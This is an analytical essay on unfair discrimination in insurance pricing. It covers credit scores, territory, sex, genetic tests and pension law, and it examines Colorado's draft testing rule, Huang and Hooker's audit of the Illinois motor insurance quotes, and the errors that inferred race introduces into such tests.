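Kiplinger's *A California Court Just Upheld Higher Insurance Rates for Single Drivers* lists four states that have banned credit scores in motor insurance: California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169*, a 2021 memo on a Colorado bill against unfair discrimination in insurance, argues that other states should also base prices mainly on driving. It cites an earlier investigation of more than 2 billion price quotes, which found that single drivers with poor credit paid a national median of $1,200 more than those with the best credit.

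In Colorado, drivers with a clean record and poor credit paid $2,773 on average, while those with a drunk-driving conviction and excellent credit paid $1,632. Consumer Reports calls this difference "patently unfair". The figures do not show that either price was a bad estimate of claims. The Federal Trade Commission found that drivers with low credit-based insurance scores cost insurers much more than high scorers with similar driving histories, so the gap could accurately reflect expected claims. The objection is about responsibility, since a driver who chose to drive drunk pays less than one who fell behind on her bills.

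The bans on credit scores therefore fit the political view best. The causal view partly supports them, because nobody has established why the scores predict claims. The adjustment view would reduce the scores' weight only slightly.

Kiplinger reports that New York prohibits occupation and education, and that Michigan prohibits gender and education. Consumer Reports describes a test of 869 online quotes from nine insurers in six states and Washington, D.C. The customer was always a 30-year-old woman with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and only her education and job changed. Three companies quoted higher prices on average when she had less education: $62 a year more at Liberty Mutual, $101 at Progressive and $115 at Geico. In Hoboken, New Jersey, Geico quoted a cashier without a high school degree $455 more than an executive with an advanced degree.

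The necessity view explains the bans on education well. A diploma requirement was also the issue in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and education is closely linked to race in the United States. Six of the nine insurers showed no average surcharge for less education, so a motor insurer can evidently do business without one. But the test covered only preliminary quotes for one type of customer, and those six may have used education in other ways.

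States rarely ban territory as a rating variable, because accidents, thefts and repair costs vary from place to place. Michigan's 2019 reform barred postal zones but still lets insurers define other territories. Groups of census tracts can predict residents' race as well as ZIP codes do, so changing the unit may not remove the proxy effect. The rule is hard to justify on any of the five views unless the new territories track differences in risk more closely.

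### Missouri's proposed standard

In November 2026 Missouri proposed a rule that would set standards for private motor insurance rates and define when they are unfairly discriminatory, according to the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Summaries of Proposed Rules*. A second proposal would limit the existing rule on rate increases to policies that insurers issue or renew before 1 January 2028. The public can comment before either change takes effect.

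Romero (2026) reports in *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* that the state's proposed package would require an actuarial justification for all rates by 2028 and ban surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in an accident. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Rate Increases* already treats a rating plan as unfairly discriminatory if it raises premiums because of certain claims that were not the driver's fault.

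The two requirements rest on different ideas of fairness. The demand for an actuarial justification follows the actuarial view. But accidents that were someone else's fault may well predict future claims, for instance because the driver often uses dangerous junctions. If so, the political view better explains the ban on using them, because the ban excludes an accurate predictor based on a judgement about responsibility, namely that people should not pay for what others did to them.

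The department estimates that the new rule will cost private companies no more than $500 in total, which suggests that it expects insurers to already have the necessary actuarial evidence.

Missouri's requirement for actuarial support does not prohibit credit scores, since insurers can easily show that the scores predict claims. A bill from state senator Karla May sought to ban them in motor policies from 28 August 2026. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Missouri bill looks to prohibit credit scores from determining car insurance*, the bill covered information obtained "directly or indirectly" from a consumer reporting agency. That wording would make it harder for an insurer to replace the score with another number based on the same records.

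### Home insurance and the two meanings of location

The case for treating location as a cause of losses is stronger in home insurance than in motor insurance, because a house stays where it is. A house on a flood plain is more likely to flood, no matter who lives there. But location also predicts race in segregated cities, which made redlining possible. In 1992 a federal appeals court held, in *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co.*, that the Fair Housing Act applies to redlining by home insurers, since people who cannot get insurance usually cannot get a mortgage.

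A more precise measure of the hazard can separate some of these meanings. Suppose a home's expected claims are $300 a year, plus $900 if it is exposed to flooding. In one postcode 40% of homes are exposed, and in another 10% are. An insurer that prices by postcode charges $660 in the first and $390 in the second. The owner of an unexposed home in the first postcode pays more than twice her expected claims because many homes nearby are exposed. If the insurer measures each property's exposure instead, she pays $300.

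Better measurement does not necessarily narrow the gap between racial groups. If Black and white owners in each postcode are equally likely to have exposed homes, each group's average premium is the same under both tariffs. Any gap between the groups then comes from where they live, which may result from past housing discrimination. On the causal view, property-level prices are fair despite this gap. A supporter of the political view could still argue that residents should not bear the whole cost.

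The US government's flood insurance programme moved towards pricing individual properties in October 2021. It now considers features such as a building's distance from water and the cost of rebuilding it, instead of relying heavily on mapped flood zones. A 2022 California regulation tries to give homeowners more control over their premiums by requiring insurers that use wildfire risk in pricing to also recognize protective work, such as clearing vegetation close to the house. The causal view explains both changes well.

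Britain has chosen more solidarity in flood insurance. Since 2016 home insurers have been able to pass the flood part of a policy to Flood Re, a reinsurance scheme partly funded by an industry levy. Flood Re charges the insurer according to the home's council tax band instead of its flood risk. It excludes homes built since 2009 to avoid encouraging building on flood plains. The political view fits this scheme best, because the homes at risk are known and Britain has decided to spread part of the cost.

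The rules on credit are less consistent. California, Maryland and Massachusetts don't let insurers use it to price home insurance. Maryland does let motor insurers use credit within limits, while Michigan bans credit scores in motor insurance and allows credit-based pricing for homes. A causal link between credit and claims is at least plausible for homes, because an owner who is short of money may postpone roof repairs. The Federal Trade Commission found little support for a similar theory about car maintenance. Michigan's combination therefore makes more sense than Maryland's on the causal view. Neither state's ban fits the actuarial view, which would permit credit in both lines.

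Claims history raises a different problem about control, because the records that US insurers share can include claims a previous owner made on the property. Water damage from before the sale may reveal a fault in the building, so a surcharge can be justified on the causal view even though the new owner did nothing wrong. If the previous owner claimed for minor losses that most people would pay for themselves, the record is weak evidence about the condition of the house. An insurer can tell the two cases apart only if it knows the cause of each claim and whether anyone repaired the damage.

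### Why life insurers may use age, sex and health

U.S. life insurance law closely follows the actuarial view. State laws commonly prohibit unfair discrimination between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". Under that wording, an insurer may charge more to a 60-year-old than to a 30-year-old, and more to someone with heart disease, because their expected claims are higher.

The danger of adverse selection strengthens the case for letting insurers use age and health, since people at high risk would otherwise have a strong reason to buy large policies. The argument is weaker for sex, because insurers and customers both know the customer's sex, and because if every insurer is banned from using it, none can offer a lower price to attract the group that is cheaper to insure.

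Most US states, Canada and Australia let life insurers price by sex. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act permits it if the insurer relies on reasonable actuarial or statistical data. The EU and Britain ban it in both life and motor insurance. Boonen and colleagues cite research suggesting that unisex mortality tables can hide differences in risk and encourage adverse selection, especially if an insurer has many more customers of one sex. An insurer that prices life cover for equal numbers of men and women will lose money if most of its customers are men.

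Race also predicted mortality, but insurers gave up using it. In 1881 Prudential cut the benefits it paid on Black customers' small life policies by a third while charging the same weekly premiums. Some states responded with laws such as the Massachusetts ban of 1884. Many insurers then avoided Black customers, and others kept separate rates where the law allowed them. Insurers had largely stopped using separate rates for new policies by the mid-1960s, but some kept collecting race-based premiums on older policies for decades.

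Lawsuits and investigations ended much of that practice. American General agreed in 2000 to settle for about $206 million over policies with race-based terms, and MetLife agreed in 2002 to settle for about $160 million. Customers could sue under the federal Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives people of every race the same right to make contracts.

Race still predicted lifespan when insurers abandoned race-based rates, since Black Americans still had shorter average lives than white Americans. The causal view explains part of the change, because poverty, working conditions and access to medical care account for much of the difference in lifespan. But insurers would have had to reject race even if the statistics had been perfect. The political view explains the change better, because under it a society may refuse to let insurers profit from an injustice or charge its victims for the consequences.

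### Genetic tests

Both the actuarial and the causal views would permit insurers to use some genetic test results, because some genes cause disease and predict early death accurately. Many countries nevertheless restrict the use of these results in life insurance, mainly to protect privacy and to avoid discouraging people from taking useful tests.

The restrictions take several forms:

- In the United States, the states set the rules for life insurance. In 2020 Florida prohibited life insurers from using genetic information unless the customer has a diagnosis of a related condition.
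- Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four in 2020.
- Britain relies on a code that the government agreed with the insurance industry in 2018. Insurers may consider a predictive test only for Huntington's disease, and only for life policies above £500,000.
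- France prohibits insurers from using genetic tests. Germany makes an exception for life policies above €300,000.
- Australian life insurers adopted a moratorium in 2019 for cover up to A$500,000. The government announced a legal ban in September 2024, and in November 2025 it introduced legislation to stop life insurers from using adverse predictive results at any level of cover.

The financial limits in Britain, Germany and the Australian moratorium deal with customers' ability to choose how much cover to buy. Suppose 999 people each have a 1% chance of dying during the policy, and one person knows from a genetic test that hers is 10%. If everyone buys £100,000 of cover, the insurer must charge £1,009 each, only £9 more than an ordinary person's expected claims. If she buys £1 million of cover and the others still buy £100,000, the price per £100,000 rises to about £1,089. A limit lets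 people with genetic risks buy ordinary cover on ordinary terms while protecting the insurer from very large policies.

This compromise balances a political decision to protect people who take tests against an actuarial concern about adverse selection. A complete ban gives more weight to the political decision, and its cost depends on how many people with bad results buy more cover than they otherwise would.

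Restricting insurers' use of genetic test results has less effect when they can still use family history. British insurers may ask whether a parent has Huntington's disease even when they cannot ask for the child's test result. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. Suppose expected claims are £40,000 for people who inherit the gene and £2,000 for those who do not. An insurer that knows only the family history would charge each person £21,000.

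Britain's code lets people volunteer favourable results, which helps those who did not inherit the gene. But if everyone in this position took a test and those with good results disclosed them, the insurer could infer that anyone who stayed silent was a carrier and charge them £40,000. The rule against asking for results would then not protect carriers. In practice many people do not take the test, so the insurer can infer less from silence. To protect carriers fully, a regulator would also have to restrict the use of family history or favourable results, and people who know they have a low risk would then pay more.

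### Why employers may not pay women smaller pensions

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to contribute 14.84% more than men to the same pension fund. Women lived longer on average, so their pensions cost more. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits sex discrimination in employment.

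The Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, but reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. A woman who dies early has still paid a price based on women's longer average life. The Court also observed, as a supporter of the causal view might argue, that men's heavier smoking might account for much of the difference. But its decision would have been the same if biology accounted for all of it.

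A simplified calculation shows what the ruling changed. Suppose men draw a pension for 15 years on average and women for 18, and ignore interest. A pension of $10,000 a year costs $150,000 for a man and $180,000 for a woman. The department had about five male employees for every woman, so an equal contribution for everyone comes to $155,000. Each man pays $5,000 more than his expected cost, and each woman pays $25,000 less than hers.

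Arizona's retirement plan instead let employees choose an annuity from one of several private insurers, all of which paid women less each month than men who had contributed the same amount. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was also unlawful. Arizona could not avoid responsibility by hiring insurers to run the plan, or by also offering employees a lump sum. The ruling applied only to benefits from future contributions, because the Court did not want to impose large unexpected costs on existing pension funds.

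Neither case prohibited insurers from pricing annuities by sex when selling them directly to individuals. In *Manhart* the Court said that an employer could give equal sums to its retirees and let them buy whatever annuities they could find. In the example, $155,000 would buy a man $10,333 a year on the open market and a woman $8,611, compared with $10,000 from the plan. If many men take the money out, the plan will have a larger share of women and cost more per member.

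The *Manhart* rule therefore depends on who arranges the annuity. The actuarial and causal views explain neither the ban nor its limits, since a woman's life expectancy is the same whether or not her employer arranges the annuity. The adjustment view can produce the same unisex price, but the rule covers only the direct use of sex, not proxies for it. The political view comes closest to explaining the rule, because Congress chose to regulate employers and left insurers mainly to the states. EU law, by contrast, applies to private insurers.

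### How the rules compare

The table gives the main rules for each variable. Rules differ a great deal among US states and Canadian provinces, so the table uses prominent examples. "No EU-wide ban" means that member states may still restrict the variable themselves.

| Variable | US states | EU | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Motor and home: most states allow territory; Michigan bars ZIP codes in motor | No EU-wide ban; rules on indirect race discrimination apply | Motor, home and annuities: allowed, subject to equality law | Motor: Ontario allows approved territories; Saskatchewan's public insurer does not use them | Motor and home: allowed |
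| Credit score | Motor: California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan ban it. Home: California, Maryland and Massachusetts exclude it | No EU-wide insurance ban; data protection law applies | Motor and home: allowed, subject to data protection law | Ontario bans it in motor but allows it in home with consent | Motor and home: privacy law restricts insurers' access to credit reports |
| Sex | Motor: California and Michigan ban it. Life and individual annuities: most states allow it. Employers' pensions: federal ban | All lines: banned in new private contracts since 2012 | All lines: banned in new private contracts since 2012 | Motor: Ontario allows it; British Columbia's public insurer does not use it. Life: allowed | All lines: allowed with reasonable data |
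| Age | Motor: California and Hawaii ban it. Life and annuities: allowed | No EU-wide ban | All lines: allowed if the insurer relies on relevant, reasonable information | Motor: Ontario allows it; British Columbia's public insurer does not use it. Life: allowed | Motor and life: allowed with reasonable data |
| Marital status | Motor: many states allow it; California proposed a ban in September 2026; Hawaii and Michigan ban it | No EU-wide ban | All lines: equality law on services does not cover it | Motor: Ontario allows it on reasonable grounds; British Columbia's public insurer does not use it | The insurance exemption in federal sex discrimination law does not cover it |
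| Genetic results | Life: most states allow them; Florida bans them without a diagnosis | Life: national rules; France bans them, Germany allows them above €300,000 | Life: only Huntington's results above £500,000, under the 2018 code | Life: insurers may not require tests or results, under the 2017 Act | Life: moratorium up to A$500,000 since 2019; government introduced a full ban in November 2025 |

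Britain prohibits insurers from pricing by sex but allows them to use marital status. Australian law does almost the reverse, because it gives insurers an exemption for sex but not for marital status. Both variables can predict claims, and people have more control over whether they marry than over their sex. A principle based on control could therefore explain the British combination but not the Australian one. Under the actuarial view, insurers could use both variables if the data supported them, so this view explains neither country's law.

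A variable that the law allows in the tariff may still not justify a price gap between groups. Britain does not ban pricing by marital status, so an insurer may charge widowed customers more than married ones. Women usually outlive their husbands, so more women than men are widowed, and the surcharge raises women's average premium more than men's. That gap may still be unacceptable, because the insurer must also avoid indirect discrimination by sex.

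## Whether price gaps remain after conditioning, and how regulators test for them

To enforce a ban on indirect discrimination, a regulator has to decide which customers to compare, how to measure the gap and how large a gap to accept. Colorado's draft test for life insurance addresses all three.

### Colorado's law and its draft test

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 21-169 in July 2021. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the law prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. It also prohibits them from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models that result in such discrimination. The state's insurance commissioner must write separate rules for each type of insurance.

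Colorado's insurance commissioner has adopted a governance rule that took effect for life insurers in 2023, and the state extended it to private motor and health insurance in 2025. The rule requires insurers to have a system for managing the risk of discrimination but sets no limit on price gaps.

The numerical limits are in a separate 2023 draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, which covers only life insurance. In early 2024, the legal publisher JD Supra expected Colorado to adopt testing rules soon, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) still described the test as a draft.

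The draft's test for premiums works as follows:

1. The insurer estimates whether each customer is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white, using the person's name and address.
2. It fits a regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover on these categories. It may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. It checks whether any group's price differs from that of white customers at the 5% significance level. If none does, testing stops.
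4. If a difference is significant, the insurer checks whether it amounts to at least 5% of the average premium rate. If it is smaller, testing stops.
5. If the difference is larger, the insurer fits two more regressions that include all its variables, one with race and one without. It then compares the coefficients on external data, such as credit scores. If a coefficient differs between the two regressions, the draft treats that variable as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must correct the problem.

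A parallel test compares how often insurers approve applications, with a tolerance of five percentage points.

In the terms of conditional demographic parity, the permitted set in the first regression is

Xₚ = {policy type, amount of cover, age, gender, tobacco use}

The short list of control variables omits health, although life insurers price on it. If heart disease is more common in one group, the resulting price gap counts against the insurer at this step. Medical history enters only in the last step, as a control, and the insurer never has to justify using it because only external data can fail the test. An insurer whose whole gap comes from medical history could therefore exceed the tolerance and have to investigate, yet have nothing to correct.

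The last step has two faults. First, it sets no minimum size for a difference between coefficients, and adding a variable to a regression almost always changes the other coefficients slightly, so nearly any external variable could fail. Second, the outcome depends on how well the regression imitates the tariff. If the regression reproduced the tariff exactly, adding race would change nothing, as in the earlier engine example, and every variable would pass.

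Connecticut may also require tests. In December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims handling, with mechanisms to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). A February 2024 bulletin already gives insurers guidelines on governing AI and describes the documents the state's insurance department might ask to see (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, still listed that bulletin as Connecticut's policy in May 2026 (NAIC, 2026). Testing claims decisions could also help with pricing audits, because biased decisions distort the loss records that auditors use to measure risk.

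### Proving that a gap is small

Colorado's draft lets an insurer stop testing as soon as it finds no statistically significant gap. But if the insurer has few customers, even a large gap may not be statistically significant. Huang and Hooker instead recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines behave in nearly the same way.

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance δ, and the insurer has to provide evidence that it is smaller:

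H₀: |gap| ≥ δ against H₁: |gap| < δ

At the 5% level, the insurer passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. It fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor collects more data.

The table applies both approaches to three invented insurers, with a tolerance of $20.

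| Insurer | Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $4 | $1 | $2 to $6 | Testing stops | Pass |
| Q | $30 | $20 | −$3 to $63 | Testing stops | Insufficient information |
| R | $40 | $5 | $32 to $48 | Insurer tests its variables | Fail |

Huang and Hooker object that Colorado's procedure is too sensitive to sample size, partly because negligible gaps become statistically significant in large datasets. The draft largely avoids that problem by allowing a tolerance, and insurer P's gap falls within it despite being statistically significant. The draft's weakness is that insurer Q avoids further testing only because it has too little data.

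Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the insurer. This is reasonable because the insurer controls the pricing system, but an insurer close to the limit needs a lot of data. Suppose a pilot study of 500 quotes gives a standard error of $10, and the tolerance is again $20. Under Huang and Hooker's formula, an insurer with a true gap of $10 needs about 3,100 quotes for an 80% chance of passing:

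500 × 10² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (20 − 10)² ≈ 3,100

The test needs about 12,400 quotes if the true gap is $15. Even a small insurer can produce that many by running its pricing formula on invented customers, provided they resemble the people it covers.

Huang and Hooker also want auditors to fix the permitted variables, the tolerance and the sample before they see any prices. Otherwise, an auditor could try several lists of permitted variables and report whichever gave the verdict they preferred. The protocol leaves the choice of list to the regulator, with auditors using the factors that the regulator recognizes as actuarially justified.

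### Quotes from 34 insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tested their method on 31,382 quotes from 34 motor insurers across 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for a year of liability cover for the same customer, the teacher with a Toyota Camry from Ritov and colleagues' analysis, who had excellent credit and no accidents. Her credit, driving record and car therefore cannot explain any price difference between areas.

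In 104 of the zip codes, at least half the residents were not white. The average quote was $482 in these majority-minority areas and $356 elsewhere, a difference of about 35%. Loss cost, the average amount insurers paid in claims per insured vehicle, was only about 12% higher.

Huang and Hooker permitted two variables, the zip code's loss cost and whether it was in Chicago. For each insurer they fitted the regression

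log(price) = μ + β × (1 if majority-minority) + γ × log(loss cost) + ψ × (1 if in Chicago) + residual

The exponential of β is the ratio of prices in majority-minority areas to prices in other areas with the same loss cost, when both are inside Chicago or both are outside it. It ranged from 1.09 at Garrison Property and Casualty to 1.43 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. At the average quote of $370, these ratios correspond to the gaps of $34 and $158 a year. Huang and Hooker used this average for every insurer, so their estimates overstate the dollar gap at companies with below-average prices and understate it at more expensive ones.

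To pass, an insurer had to show that its gap was no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and that its price ratio was between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. The paper says that no confidence interval comes close to the upper limit for the ratio, but its full results table shows otherwise. The two tolerances give very different results when applied separately.

| Tolerance | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
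|---|---|---|---|
| Gap within 5% of the average premium | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Half the insurers therefore failed only because of the 5% tolerance. The 0.80 ratio comes from US employment practice. Huang and Hooker attribute it to Colorado in one passage, but Colorado's draft contains only the 5% limits. Requiring both tests adds nothing, since any insurer within 5% is also well within the wider band that the 0.80 ratio allows.

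A regulator would therefore need a reason for choosing 5% over 20%. A 15% surcharge on a $370 policy costs the customer about $55 a year, which is hard to call trivial if risk does not justify it. But if loss cost measures risk only roughly, a 5% tolerance leaves little room for measurement error.

The 34 results are also not independent evidence, because many of the companies belong to the same groups and seem to share pricing formulas. The two State Farm companies, for instance, have the same estimated ratio of 1.248.

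### Why fixed price formulas need different standard errors

A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth because of chance. The usual formula for regressions assumes that residuals, the parts of the outcome that the regression fails to predict, are due to chance and have the same typical size for every observation. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for claims, since two identical drivers can have very different claims in the same year.

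A pricing formula always gives the same customer the same quote. When an auditor fits a simple regression to these quotes, the residuals therefore show only where the regression fails to match the insurer's more complicated formula, and the mismatch may be worse in some areas than others. The only randomness comes from which customers and areas the auditor samples.

Suppose an auditor compares average prices in 800 white areas and 100 minority areas. The typical residual is $20 in the white areas and $60 in the minority areas. The correct standard error of the gap is

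√(20²/800 + 60²/100) ≈ $6.04

The usual formula pools all the residuals and gives $2.92, so the estimate looks twice as precise as it is. If the residuals are $60 in white areas and $20 in minority areas, the two results swap, and the usual formula makes the estimate look too uncertain. An auditor cannot correct for this with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error varies.

Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" estimator, which accounts for the size of the residual at each observation. In Illinois, the corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones, and the two differed by more than 15% at 14 insurers. The price gaps were so large that the correction did not change any verdict on conditional demographic parity.

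The correction mattered much more for their proxy test, which checks whether the coefficient on loss cost shifts when the regression also includes the racial make-up of the area. The variance of the difference between the two coefficients, φ and φ′, is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 × Cov(φ, φ′)

The usual calculation leaves out the covariance term, as if the two estimates were independent. But both regressions use the same quotes, so the estimates rise and fall together. If each has a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4, whereas the usual calculation gives 14.1.

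In Illinois, including the last term reduced the standard error by 92% on average. Without it, none of the 34 shifts was significant. With it, all 34 were, and 16 also exceeded the 10% threshold that Huang and Hooker set for a meaningful shift. (They give the figure as 17 in one passage, but their full table lists 16.)

### Loss cost as both permitted variable and suspected proxy

This audit uses loss cost in two incompatible ways. In the first test it counts as a legitimate reason for higher prices in minority areas, while in the second it is treated as a possible stand-in for race. Huang and Hooker chose it for the second test because it was the only rating variable in the public data.

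The two tests are also less independent than they look. By the algebra of regression,

shift in the loss cost coefficient = β × k

Here β is the racial gap from the first test, and k measures how strongly majority-minority status is associated with loss cost, after allowing for Chicago. All the insurers quoted in the same zip codes, so k is the same for each of them, about 0.09 by the paper's figures. Every insurer with a gap must therefore also have a shift, so finding 34 significant shifts adds almost nothing to finding 34 gaps.

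The 10% threshold adds something, but it doesn't single out the insurers with the largest gaps, because it applies to the shift divided by the original loss cost coefficient. An insurer whose prices hardly respond to loss cost can therefore exceed it with a small gap. USAA Casualty counts as a proxy discriminator, with a relative shift of 11.5% and a gap of $35, while State Farm Mutual does not, with a relative shift of 7.4% and a gap of $92. The published figures imply loss cost coefficients of about 0.07 for USAA Casualty and 0.28 for State Farm Mutual.

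A flag also does not prove that the insurer uses a proxy. The loss cost figures come from the state's insurance department, but insurers may base prices on their own estimates for territories they define themselves. On average, the regressions explained only 44% of the variation in an insurer's prices. The rest reflects parts of the tariff that the auditor cannot see, some of which may correlate with race for reasons unrelated to how the insurer uses loss cost.

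If a regulator accepted these flags, loss cost would fail Boonen et al.'s proposed criterion that a permitted variable must not act as a proxy. The regulator would then have to remove it from the list of permitted variables, leaving only the Chicago indicator to account for differences in risk. On the adjustment view, the regulator could keep loss cost and ask insurers to reduce its weight, but would need claims data to work out by how much.

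### The dispute over the Illinois quotes

The quotes come from a 2017 investigation by Larson, Angwin, Kirchner and Mattu for ProPublica, a US news organization, and Consumer Reports. They concluded that minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than white areas with the same risk. The industry's Insurance Information Institute replied with an article by Lynch, "Why ProPublica's auto insurance report is inaccurate, unfair and irresponsible". In Huang and Hooker's summary, the objection is that an area's overall loss cost is an imperfect substitute for each insurer's own model of risk.

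This is a serious objection, since an area's average may not reflect what one careful teacher costs to insure. Suppose she costs $100 more to insure in a typical minority area, because of traffic or repair costs, and insurers charge her $100 more. If the published figures capture only $60 of that difference, the regression will show a $40 gap that looks like discrimination. If the figures overstate the difference, they could hide a real gap.

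The figures give some reason to doubt that loss cost measures what insurers price on. They imply that, at all 34 insurers, a 10% higher loss cost goes with a price less than 3% higher. Either insurers largely ignore local losses when they price this driver, or they rely on a different measure of local risk. The industry's argument holds only if the second explanation is correct, but the public data are not enough to establish which one is.

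The objection explains less well why the gaps differ so much between insurers. The teacher, her car and the roads are the same whichever company she asks, so her expected losses in a given area should be similar. Yet the premium ratio is 1.09 at one company and 1.43 at another. Differences in expenses or claims handling could explain part of this range, but it is unlikely that both ratios accurately price the same difference in risk. So at least some of the larger gaps probably reflect the insurers' pricing choices.

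The data have other limits:

- The loss figures are from 2012–2014, but the quotes are from 2017.
- The quotes are not premiums that customers paid. If minority customers more often chose the cheaper insurers, the gap in actual premiums would be smaller.
- The study covers one type of driver, so it says nothing about how insurers treat people with poor credit or past accidents.
- Race is a property of the zip code. A white teacher and a Black teacher in the same area get the same quote, so the study measures what it costs to live in a minority area.
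- The definition of a minority area has a sharp cut-off at 50%. In the analysis by Ritov and colleagues, moving a similar cut-off changed the verdict on Progressive in California.

Huang and Hooker accept most of these limits and present the study as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any company.

### How inferred race distorts a test

An insurer's own records would avoid some of these problems, but most insurers do not know their customers' race. Colorado's draft would require them to estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), and New York lets them infer it. Starting in 2013, US regulators used an earlier version of the method, without first names, in discrimination cases against car lenders.

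The earlier version combines two facts, how common a surname is in each racial group and where members of each group live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If an area is home to 0.10% of the country's Black population and 0.02% of its white population, someone there with that surname has an 83% probability of being Black, which is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02). BIFSG multiplies by a third term for the first name. Both versions assume that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often untrue, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other.

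To put race into a regression, an analyst usually assigns each person to the most probable group. Some people then end up in the wrong one, and each group's average price becomes a mixture:

average for people labelled j = Σₖ (share of them who really belong to k) × (average for k)

Xin and colleagues measured these errors among 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people can state their race when they register. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% had reported being white. The method labelled about a third of Black voters as white.

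If only Black and white voters are counted, and Black voters pay exactly $100 more, North Carolina's error rates would produce a measured gap of $66, about a third too small. People labelled Black would pay $77 more than the true white average, because some of them are white, and people labelled white would pay $11 more, because some of them are Black. Xin and colleagues prove that differences between groups must shrink in this way if the errors are balanced, meaning that as many Black people are labelled white as the reverse. They describe the errors in their data as fairly balanced, although the method labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and only 82,036 white voters as Black.

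A second source of error can widen the measured gap. Because the method uses people's addresses, it tends to assign them to the most common group in their area. Suppose two areas have equal populations. One is 90% Black and everyone there pays $120 a month, while the other is 10% Black and everyone there pays $100. Black residents pay $118 on average and white residents $102, a gap of $16. If the method assigns everyone to their area's majority group, the measured gap is $20.

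Xin and colleagues found both effects when they matched the voters to average motor premiums for their zip code, age and gender. The premiums were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters. To isolate the mixing effect, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported race, then regrouped the voters by inferred race. The last two columns control for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment.

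| Group | Reported race | Mixing effect only | Inferred race | Reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the gap for Black voters by more than a third, but the link with location increased it by more than that. The gap based on inferred race was 29% too large without controls and 31% too large with them. For Hispanic and Asian voters, using inferred race understated the gap without controls and had little effect with them.

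The errors were closely related to geography. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had above its expected share, the method's net overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. After accounting for this pattern, the remaining errors were still correlated with the part of prices that reported race did not explain, even with controls for local income, poverty and unemployment.

The North Carolina figures may exaggerate the role of location because the dataset has the same premium for all voters of the same age and gender in a zip code. An insurer's prices would also vary with credit, driving history and vehicle. Studies of lending, however, have found errors in both directions.

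These errors are large enough to change the result of a test. If the true gap is 7% and mixing reduces it by a third, the insurer reports less than 5% and, under Colorado's draft, stops testing. If the true gap is 4% and inferred race inflates it by 31%, the insurer reports 5.2% and has to test its variables. More data would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the error. Colorado's draft also does not say how to turn probabilities into categories. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice of cut-off can strongly affect the estimated gap.

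One recommendation is to use inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. Researchers can also calculate the range of price gaps consistent with the inferred race probabilities, instead of a single figure. If the whole range is within the tolerance, the insurer can pass without anyone knowing its customers' race. If the range is wide, the regulator needs better data.

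### The data that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence in the Illinois dispute would be each insurer's estimate of the cost of insuring the teacher in every zip code, along with the claims of similar drivers. If the estimates matched the claims and accounted for the price gaps, the industry's objection would be correct. If the gaps remained, ProPublica's conclusion would be much harder to dispute. Insurers have this information, but the public does not.

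A wider test of whether price gaps remain after conditioning requires each customer's premium, every rating factor, several years of claims and self-reported race. The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study of credit scores came closest to having these data, but its policies dated from 2000 and 2001.

A new study would have to be large because claims vary widely between people. Suppose claims average $400 a year with a standard deviation of $2,000. A regulator would then need roughly 220,000 policy-years from each of two groups to estimate the difference between them to within about $10 with 90% confidence. Few insurers have that many minority customers, so the regulator would probably have to pool data from several companies.

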